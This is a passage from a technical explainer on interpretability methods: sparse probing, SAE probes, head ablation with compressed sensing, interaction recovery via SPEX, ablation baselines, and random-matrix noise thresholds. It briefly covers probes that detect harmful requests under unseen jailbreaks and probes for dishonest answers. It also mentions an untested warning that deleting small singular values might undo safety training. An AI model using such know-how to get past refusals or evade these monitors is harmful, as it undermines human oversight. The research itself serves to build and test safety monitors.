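Trying every subset of units is infeasible, as it is when minimising the L0 count. The fastest alternative scores each unit separately by the size of the difference between its average activation on positive and negative examples, then keeps the top $s$. The Lasso trains a probe on all the units with an L1 penalty and keeps those with the largest weights. Greedy methods add units one at a time, as matching pursuit does, or start with many and repeatedly drop those with the smallest weights. Exact methods search for the best subset but rule out most candidates without testing them.

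Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared several of these methods on language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, or to 50 for the exact search, which they stopped after a minute. The table gives F1 scores on new examples, averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| Method | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 | Seconds |
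|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method does almost as well as the one that needs the most compute. Eight neurons picked at random also do fairly well, so many different sets of neurons must contain information about the same concept. This makes the concept easier to predict, but it also makes it harder to tell which neurons the network uses.

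### Dedicated neurons and shared ones

Gurnee and colleagues studied more than 100 concepts, from parts of speech to the occupation of a named person, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured neuron activations just after the nonlinear function inside a layer. That function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have a recognizable meaning.

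Some concepts seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron in Pythia-1B was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. In Pythia-70M, setting a French neuron to zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8 per cent and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons as Pythia-70M, the same experiment raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

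For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers found single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from pairs sharing just one of its words. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Three of them responded to "social security", and their summed activations separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. This is an example of superposition in a real language model. Phrases are well suited to superposition because two different phrases of the same length can't end at the same token, so they never interfere by being active together.

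A probe that improves as $s$ grows doesn't establish superposition. "Athlete" may need several neurons because each sport has its own neuron, and "living female footballer" may need three because it combines three simpler concepts.

On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but the number representing parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with model size. The representation of falsehood did not appear to be sparse. Probes became more accurate at telling true statements from false ones as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90 per cent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detects a reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood itself.

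### Why a good predictor may be the wrong unit

One neuron predicted whether a token belonged to the title of a scientific paper, with an F1 score above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Headings hardly affected the score because they are rare among randomly chosen negative examples.

Other neurons predicted a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive, but switching these neurons off one at a time barely changed the model's answers to such questions. The model may have computed the facts earlier, or other neurons may carry the same information. A sparse probe tends to miss such duplicates because a second copy adds nothing to its accuracy.

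The Lasso has the same problem. If two units have identical values on every input, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does the penalty as long as the weights don't have opposite signs. The Lasso may then keep either unit or split the weight between them. If the units are nearly identical, which one it keeps can depend on chance variation in the sample.

More data doesn't always solve this. The irrepresentable condition, which the statisticians Peng Zhao and Bin Yu named in 2006, describes when the Lasso reliably finds the right variables. It involves a linear regression that predicts each irrelevant unit from the relevant ones. The regression's coefficients are added up, with the sign reversed for any relevant unit that has a negative weight in the true solution. The condition requires this total to be between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant unit.

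Two units are enough to show what happens otherwise. Let the label be $+1$ on half the inputs and $-1$ on the rest. Unit 1 equals the label exactly, while unit 2 equals twice the label plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Unit 1 is plainly the right choice. Predicting unit 2 from unit 1 gives a coefficient of 2, however, so the condition fails. With unlimited data, the Lasso minimises

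$$(1 - w_1 - 2w_2)^2 + w_2^2 + \lambda\,(|w_1| + |w_2|) .$$

For $\lambda$ between $2/3$ and 4, the solution is $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = (4 - \lambda)/10$, so the Lasso keeps only the wrong unit. For smaller positive values it keeps both, with $w_1 = 1 - 3\lambda/2$ and $w_2 = \lambda/2$. No positive $\lambda$ selects unit 1 alone, because unit 2 produces the same output with half the weight and so has a smaller penalty. A probe using only unit 2 is right 97.7 per cent of the time, so its accuracy gives little indication that it uses the wrong unit.

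Ranking by mean difference makes the same mistake here, since the difference is 4 for unit 2 and 2 for unit 1. An exact search for the best single unit would choose unit 1.

Rescaling the units to equal variance fixes this example, because the coefficient falls to 0.89, but it doesn't fix every case. Suppose the label depends equally on two uncorrelated units, and an irrelevant third unit has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Regressing the third unit on the other two gives coefficients that add up to 1.2, so the Lasso includes the third unit however much data it has.

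Scale matters for SAEs too, because latents differ in typical size. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) warn in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that ranking latents by mean difference can favour a large one that discriminates poorly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which evaluates iterative sparse codes by probing, first divides each latent by its average value when active.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

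If latents correspond to concepts better than neurons do, a probe on a few latents should need less data and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs of up to a million latents. They chose 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

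They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To avoid crediting SAEs with lucky wins, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the best validation score, and applies it to new test data. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain at any training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples, or at any share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, although they were expected to help under these harder conditions.

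Flipping up to half the training labels made validation scores unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average. The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

In eight datasets, the test data differed from the training data, for example through translation into another language. Ordinary logistic regression usually performed better on these. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. The latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It detected an English expression, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", had suggested a concept.

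The results for SAE probes also depended on the choice of baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over the whole passage instead of reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 datasets. The pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.2 per cent for last-token SAE probes. Their share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added a baseline that also used the whole passage, a probe on the raw activations that learns how much weight to give each token. Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic in an earlier post, before they tried stronger baselines.

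The number of latents in an SAE hardly affected the probes, but SAEs with more active latents per input gave better probes. Both results fit the evidence on how to train SAEs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found the second in their work on sparsity.

### Harmful requests and other later tests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. Their test set used jailbreaks (text added to a request to get past a model's refusals) that did not appear in training. An ordinary linear probe still had an AUC above 0.999. Probes using about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

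Part of the trouble was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. When the team trained a dense linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC on the new jailbreaks fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE trained further on chat data. It mattered little whether the team chose latents by mean difference or by an L1 penalty. These results and other failures of SAEs on practical tasks led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

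Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to this use of the evidence, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind team, replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concept.

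Marks is right that the test combines two questions. A request might count as harmful for any of a dozen reasons, in which case no small set of latents would be enough, even if the latents were correct. Synthetic data can separate the questions, because there the concept can be a single known feature. Probes on SAE latents also performed poorly in *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature has a linear direction by construction, so at least some of the deficit comes from the SAEs.

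There is less evidence on very rare concepts. To test scarce data, Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the number of examples in both classes, but a developer looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour might have three examples of it and thousands of ordinary ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all the ordinary examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUC of their best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers. The gain had almost disappeared by 50 positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim don't report an advantage for SAE probes.

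Newer SAE designs haven't clearly improved the results. One design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) outperformed the alternatives on a standard probing test with five datasets, but only marginally on the collection of 113. The larger collection is probably the better guide. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found it the most reliable of the SAE quality tests he examined, although it was still poor at distinguishing variants of one design. When the five-dataset test used a single latent, the best of four variants was different for each of three training seeds.

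A high score also doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with core components frozen at random values matched fully trained ones when the probe used only the best latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any label by chance.

### Reading the selected latents

Sparse probes have been more useful for finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. They corrected the dataset before the main comparison, which also helped the ordinary probes.

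Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human- and AI-written text, where the AI passages ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. They could also find it without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly.

In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, predictions from a single latent matched the vote more often than those from a probe with 128 latents, and much more often than those from logistic regression on the raw activations. All three methods did about equally well on the whole test set.

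Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people read the latents and remove the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of this in which a language model ranked eight latents by their descriptions. Keeping only the top one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. The gain for "living room" recovered little of the loss from translation, because the most relevant latent was the one that didn't respond to French.

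## Finding the components a behaviour depends on

Several of the neurons described in the last section as the best predictors of a concept made almost no difference when researchers switched them off. To find the components a behaviour depends on, researchers have to intervene. They switch off part of the network (ablation) and measure how much worse the network performs.

Many of these experiments use attention heads, which pick out the earlier tokens that are relevant to the current one and copy information from them. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all. The simplest experiment switches off one head at a time and ranks the heads by how much the model's performance drops. This takes 1,024 evaluations, each of which runs the model on a set of questions. A greedy search looks for the five heads that cause the largest drop when switched off together.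 It switches off the head with the largest effect, tests all the others again with that head off, and repeats until it has five. This takes about 5,120 evaluations.

### Ablations as measurements

If only a handful of heads matter, nearly all of those evaluations test heads that don't. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switch off random groups of heads instead and work out each head's effect from the results. Their model is

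$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon .$$

Here $y$ contains accuracies instead of activations. Its $i$th entry is the model's accuracy in run $i$, relative to the intact model's accuracy. The matrix $\Phi$ has a row for each run and a column for each head, with a 1 where the head is off and a 0 where it is on. The entry $x_j$ is the effect of switching off head $j$, which is strongly negative if the task depends on that head. The error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $y$ that $\Phi x$ does not account for.

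The method assumes that only a few heads matter for any one task, so $x$ is sparse. It also assumes that the heads' effects roughly add up, so switching off two heads lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from switching off each one alone.

This is closer to the engineer's problem than dictionary learning is, because the researcher chooses $\Phi$. The researcher also decides which heads are switched off together, which avoids many of the problems that correlated units cause for the Lasso.

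With $N = 1{,}024$ heads, of which $k = 5$ matter, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 27. Multiplying by two, the constant that fitted the earlier experiments with random matrices, gives 53. Neither figure strictly applies to a matrix of zeros and a few ones, and Bair and colleagues use the formula only as motivation. They used 100 runs for maths problems. They estimated $x$ with the Lasso and kept the five heads with the most negative coefficients. They had to keep the penalty small because a larger one set most or all of the coefficients to zero, so the heads could not be ranked.

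Each of the 100 runs switched off about 2 per cent of the heads, or roughly 20, so each head was off in about two runs. If the entries of $\Phi$ were drawn independently at this rate, about 13 per cent of the heads would never be off, and the regression could not estimate their effects. Bair and colleagues therefore preferred a balanced design, in which every head is off about equally often.

### Five heads out of 1,024

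The maths problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of school-level word problems. The search used 100 of them, and the final test used the full dataset. The intact model solved 78.5 per cent. Removing the top five heads lowered this by 40.6 points on average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6.0 points. On four general benchmarks, removing the top five heads lowered average accuracy by only 1.0 point.

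The next table compares search methods on four tasks. It shows the drop after removing five heads, in percentage points, with the number of evaluations in brackets. Each figure comes from a single search, so the maths figure differs from the average above.

| Search method | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated greedy | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
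| One head at a time | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Lasso, random design | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 85.4 (400) | 28.3 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced design | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

The balanced design did better than the random one on code and rhyming with the same number of evaluations. It did at least as well on maths and swearing with half as many evaluations. It came close to or beat the one-at-a-time search on every task except rhyming. Repeated greedy search still found the most damaging sets.

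The evaluation counts exclude the search for good settings. For each model and task, Bair and colleagues tried several combinations of the number of runs and the share of heads to switch off, then kept the combination that identified the heads that reduced performance most when switched off. They recommend starting with three values of each setting. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. The method therefore saves evaluations only for someone who already knows good settings or can reuse them.

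The heads seem to support a skill and not just performance on one dataset. Disabling the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate set of arithmetic questions by 60.2 points, and disabling those found with the arithmetic questions lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models concentrate their skills in fewer heads, since their accuracy tends to drop more. This pattern is less clear when the drop is measured as a share of each model's original accuracy. On GSM8K, the five heads account for about 69 per cent of the accuracy of the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, and about 52 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model.

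### How far to trust the list

The Lasso's list shares few heads with the one-at-a-time list. With 100 runs, the Lasso's top five contained on average a third of the other method's top five, and its top two contained one of the other method's top two. With 300 runs, the overlap in the top five rose to 53 per cent.

Bair and colleagues attribute this to how few heads matter. Removing just two, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, lowers GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. The heads in the other three places have small effects, and their order depends on noise. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model had already identified these two heads, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This is better evidence that the two heads matter than the size of the drop, because it came from a different method.

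The design makes errors lower down the list likely. Two important heads, each switched off in two runs, will spoil about four of the 100 runs. Of the other 1,022 heads, about one on average will by chance be switched off only in those four runs, and the regression can easily attribute some of the effect to it.

The top heads are necessary for good performance on a task but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads and switched off most of the others, and the model did badly. The list therefore identifies the heads whose removal hurts the task most, but the task also depends on heads outside the list.

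The loss on general benchmarks was small partly because Bair and colleagues removed "universal heads" from the lists. These were heads in the first two layers that turned up for many different tasks. Switching off one of them, head 29 in layer 1, lowered scores on those benchmarks by 37.9 points and made the model repeat itself on maths problems.

The assumption of sparsity can also fail. On a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, no search method found five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal substantially lowered accuracy. In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head lowered accuracy to about chance, both on this test and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing it hardly affected most tasks in other formats. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions about any kind of knowledge, so a researcher who had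 tested only hazardous knowledge would have misread its role.

### Do the effects add?

One way to test additivity is to fit an additive model on some ablations and use it to predict the results of others. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) did this, mainly for image networks, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. One network, a ResNet-50, had 22,720 components, each a filter that detects a small visual pattern. For each image, they recorded how strongly the network favoured the right answer in 100,000 runs, each with a random 5 per cent of the filters switched off. They estimated every filter's effect by ordinary least squares, which, without a sparsity assumption, takes at least as many runs as components.

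On new random ablations, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results, which corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variance. Adding up the effects of switching off each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34. The effects don't add exactly, because if they did, this sum would have predicted every result perfectly. The regression does better because it measures what a filter contributes on average when 5 per cent of the others are missing too.

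An additive model can still be useful. Shah and colleagues used theirs to choose eight filters whose removal lowered the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent without changing its overall accuracy.

Additivity fails badly when two components can do the same job. Suppose a behaviour works as long as at least one of two heads is on. Switching off either head alone has no effect, so a search that tests one head at a time scores both at zero. Bair and colleagues' regression would usually miss them too, because with 100 runs and each head off twice, both are off in the same run in only about 1 in 25 designs.

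GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the name, a backup head that normally does little takes over. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one study found that such backups restore about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablating a single head shows less than a third of what it contributes.

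They recommend a second kind of experiment for such cases. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt that breaks the behaviour, then restores one component's activations from the original prompt. If two components are redundant, restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both, restoring only one does nothing, but switching off either one shows that the behaviour depends on it.

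In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the two experiments to classify connections between components. A connection that matters only when they restore it belongs to a redundant group (an OR gate), and one that matters only when they remove it belongs to a group whose members are all needed (an AND gate). Connections that matter in both experiments have additive effects. The OR gates they found in language models typically joined backup paths for the same function.

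### Interactions as Fourier coefficients

A more general approach is to give every group of components its own term. Let $f(S)$ be the model's score when the components in the set $S$ are off. Any such function has a Fourier expansion

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^N} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S) ,$$

where both sums run over all subsets of the $N$ components. The sign of each term depends on whether an even or odd number of the components in $T$ are off. The coefficients of single components describe additive effects, and those of larger sets describe interactions.

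For the redundant pair, the score is 1 unless both components are off. The coefficients are then

$$F(\varnothing) = \tfrac34, \qquad F(\{1\}) = F(\{2\}) = \tfrac14, \qquad F(\{1,2\}) = -\tfrac14 .$$

The expansion correctly gives $\tfrac34 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$ with both components off. Dropping the last coefficient leaves the best additive model, which predicts 1.25 for the intact network and 0.25 with both components off. This model explains two thirds of the variance over the four cases.

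If the behaviour needs both components, the score is 1 only when both are on, and all four coefficients are $\tfrac14$. Switching off component $i$ changes the score by $-2F(\{i\})$ on average over the states of the others, which is $-\tfrac12$ for each component in both examples. An additive regression on all four cases therefore gives a component with a backup the same effect as an indispensable one. The coefficient $F(\{1,2\})$ is negative for the redundant pair and positive when the behaviour needs both, so its sign distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

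The difficulty is that $N$ components have $2^N$ coefficients. Among 1,024 heads, there are 523,776 pairs alone, and 178 million triples. But if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, finding the rest is again a sparse recovery problem.

### Choosing the ablations with a code

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) solves this problem for parts of a model's input. The components are words, sentences or image patches, and masking a component switches it off. A model rates "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive because of the combination of "never" and "fails", but additive methods credit each word separately with positive sentiment.

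A Lasso over all interactions would have far too many columns, so SPEX chooses the masks to make the search easier. It starts with $2^b$ masks, arranged so that the $2^N$ coefficients are grouped into $2^b$ sums (256 when $b = 8$), which a fast transform computes from the model's scores. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient, and the remaining step is to identify the set $T$ it belongs to.

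To do this, SPEX repeats all the masks with a chosen group of inputs flipped, so that masked inputs become visible and visible ones masked. Flipping reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. Flipping one input at a time would reveal every member of $T$ but take $N$ repeats. SPEX instead chooses its groups using an error-correcting code like those used in digital communications. For sets of up to $t$ inputs, it needs only about $t \log_2 N$ repeats and can tolerate some wrong signs. SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it identifies from the other sums, which may leave another coefficient on its own.

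Kang and colleagues use three such arrangements of masks, so the total number of runs is about

$$3 \cdot 2^b \cdot t \log_2 N .$$

With $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, this is 31,488 runs for inputs with 93 to 215 parts and 39,168 for inputs with 467 to 973. The number of runs grows slowly with input length but is large even for short inputs.

They measure faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's scores that the recovered function explains on new random masks. The comparison below is with LIME, a popular method that fits a Lasso to individual inputs, without interaction terms.

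| Task | Parts of the input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Questions about one passage | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 |

For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX used only about 100 coefficients on average. The additive model explains most of the variance in the reviews, and interactions add 12 to 17 points. For the passages, more than half of the variance remains unexplained even with interactions. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse.

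### Learning the interactions with decision trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that if a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets within it usually do too. For a set of three words, these are its pairs and single words. In two tasks, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

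Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one component at a time. For the redundant pair, a tree first checks component 1 and returns 1 if it is on. If component 1 is off, the tree checks component 2 and returns 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off.

We can compute the Fourier coefficients from the tree by working upwards and taking half the sum and half the difference of the two branches at each question. The lower question gives a constant of $\tfrac12$ and a coefficient of $\tfrac12$ for component 2. Combining this with the value 1 from the other branch gives $\tfrac34$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, the same coefficients as before.

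ProxySPEX masks random subsets, fits a large sum of such trees to the model's scores, and keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tasks Butler and colleagues examined. ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than additive methods. Its faithfulness kept rising with more runs, while the Lasso's levelled off because more data can't help it represent an interaction. Trees do poorly when the assumption is false. They lost their advantage in a synthetic test where every interaction involved five components and none of the smaller sets mattered.

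Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions on American history. They took three layers at a time, or 96 heads, and measured accuracy on 120 questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of the heads switched off. They then used these measurements to choose which heads to keep when only a given number could remain. On the remaining 111 questions, the sets chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen with the Lasso and the best of 5,000 random sets, in the early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more of the variation in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

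About half of the 96 heads were off in each run, so every pair was off together in about a quarter of the 5,000 runs. Bair and colleagues switched off only 2 per cent at a time. This low rate keeps the model working and makes additivity a reasonable approximation, but it provides almost no information about backups. Switching off half of all 1,024 heads would probably leave the model unable to answer anything. Butler and colleagues avoided this by working on three layers at a time and scaling up the output of the remaining heads.

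Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K. Disabling the heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, and disabling those that their own Lasso method found with 300 lowered it by 41.1. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of evaluations, but it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important heads, while the Lasso searched the whole model. The test also suits an additive method, because the goal is to find a few heads that are individually damaging to disable. Interactions did help in the pruning experiment, where the goal is to find heads that work well together.

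### What replaces the missing output

Switching off a head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. These methods can give very different estimates of how much a behaviour depends on the head.

Suppose a head outputs 5 on every input and later layers depend on that constant. Zero ablation, which replaces the output with 0, would do great damage even though the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, would change nothing. But the average can be a value that the head never produces. If a head outputs $-1$ and $1$ equally often and the next layer uses only the absolute value, the mean of 0 breaks the computation, while resampling the output from another input does no harm. However,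 if a head outputs a person's name, resampling might substitute the wrong name, which could disrupt later layers more than having no name at all.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried, and spoofing is the harm from the misleading value put in its place. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

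$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss when the component always outputs } a\big] .$$

This constant carries no more information about the input than zero does, so any extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as the mean. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful ablation, which takes each component's output from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. Zero ablation can therefore change which components seem important, as well as how important they seem.

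Bair and colleagues and Butler and colleagues used zero ablation, and Shah and colleagues set the weights of each component to zero. Bair and colleagues' main result doesn't seem to depend on this choice, since replacing the outputs of the top five maths heads with their means still lowered GSM8K accuracy by 36.3 points. They ran this check only for the maths heads. The result for the universal heads is more doubtful, because one of them attends almost entirely to the start-of-text marker and may output something close to a constant.

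Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to take replacement activations from a deliberately chosen prompt, because the choice of prompt determines which property the experiment traces. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal the components that handle the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveal those that handle the language. Neither experiment finds components that respond the same way to both of its prompts, even if the model can't answer without them.

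## Telling structure from noise

The significance of a pattern in a network's activations depends on what chance would have produced, much as the damage from an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. In thousands of dimensions, chance alone produces striking patterns.

### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose we record $n$ activation vectors whose coordinates are all independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is then 1 in every direction. But principal component analysis works from the sample covariance matrix,

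$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} y^{(i)} y^{(i)\top} ,$$

and the eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances along the principal components, are far from equal. In 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how they spread. If $d$ and $n$ are large and $\gamma = d/n$ is at most 1, the eigenvalues have the density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt\gamma)^2 ,$$

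between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and practically none fall outside this range. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $\sqrt\gamma$ is 0.64 and the eigenvalues run from 0.13 to 2.69. The first principal component seems to have about twenty times the variance of the last, in data with no structure at all.

Now add a real feature with unit direction $a$, which raises the variance along $a$ from 1 to $1 + \theta$. Whether it shows up depends on a sharp threshold, which Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché discovered in 2005. If $\theta$ is below $\sqrt\gamma$, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise, and its eigenvector $\hat a$ is almost perpendicular to $a$. Above the threshold,

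$$\lambda_{\max} \approx (1 + \theta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right), \qquad (a \cdot \hat a)^2 \approx \frac{1 - \gamma/\theta^2}{1 + \gamma/\theta} .$$

In the example, $\theta$ has to exceed 0.64. At $\theta = 1$, the feature doubles the variance along its direction, but the largest eigenvalue is 2.82, barely above the noise. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.42, so the estimate is about 50 degrees off and more than half of its squared length is noise. Ten times as many activations would raise the squared cosine to 0.92.

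Sparse features are especially hard to find with principal component analysis. A feature that is active on 1 per cent of inputs, with the value 5, adds a variance of only $25 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.25$. Anyone who knew its direction could read it easily, since its active value is five times the standard deviation of the noise. Principal component analysis would need about 67,000 activations to detect it, because it uses only the covariance matrix, which does not show that the feature is sparse. Dictionary learning makes use of that sparsity.

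All these figures assume independent activations, but activations from tokens in the same text are not independent. As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 vectors are really 2,500 independent vectors repeated four times each. The covariance matrix is then the same as for $n = 2{,}500$, so noise eigenvalues reach 5.2 and the threshold for $\theta$ rises to 1.28. A researcher who kept 2.69 as the cut-off would mistake many noise components for real ones. Setting $n$ to the number of texts is safer than using the number of tokens, though pessimistic. Real activations also vary much more in some coordinates than in others, which spreads the noise eigenvalues further.

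### Large and small singular values of the weights

Weight matrices suit this theory better. A newly initialized network's weights are independent random numbers, so the Marchenko-Pastur law fits them, and later departures from it come from training. For a $1{,}024 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $W$ whose entries have variance $\sigma^2$, the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues of $WW^\top$) lie between $32\sigma$ and $96\sigma$ at initialization.

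In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with this law. The query matrices, which help determine which tokens each attention head attends to, had many singular values above the upper edge. The singular values of the matrices that write the heads' output back into the network mostly fell within the noise range. Singular vectors outside the range also tended to align with the principal components of the layer's activations. In one BERT matrix, the best match had a cosine above 0.5, whereas the best match for a random direction in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12.

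Staats and colleagues tested what the components do by sorting each Pythia matrix's singular values into tenths by size and setting one tenth to zero in every matrix of the same type. Removing the largest tenth greatly worsened the model's predictions. In the matrices leading into and out of a layer's neurons, removing the smallest tenth also did more harm than removing some of the middle ones. Training had pushed some of these matrices' singular values below the range expected from noise, which can't happen in a square matrix because that range starts at zero.

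The order of removal and fine-tuning also mattered. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned it first, the same removal lowered accuracy sharply. They think this explains why one earlier study found small singular values essential while another improved a model by deleting them, since only the first had fine-tuned its model beforehand. They also warn that deleting small singular values could undo a model's safety training, but they didn't test this.

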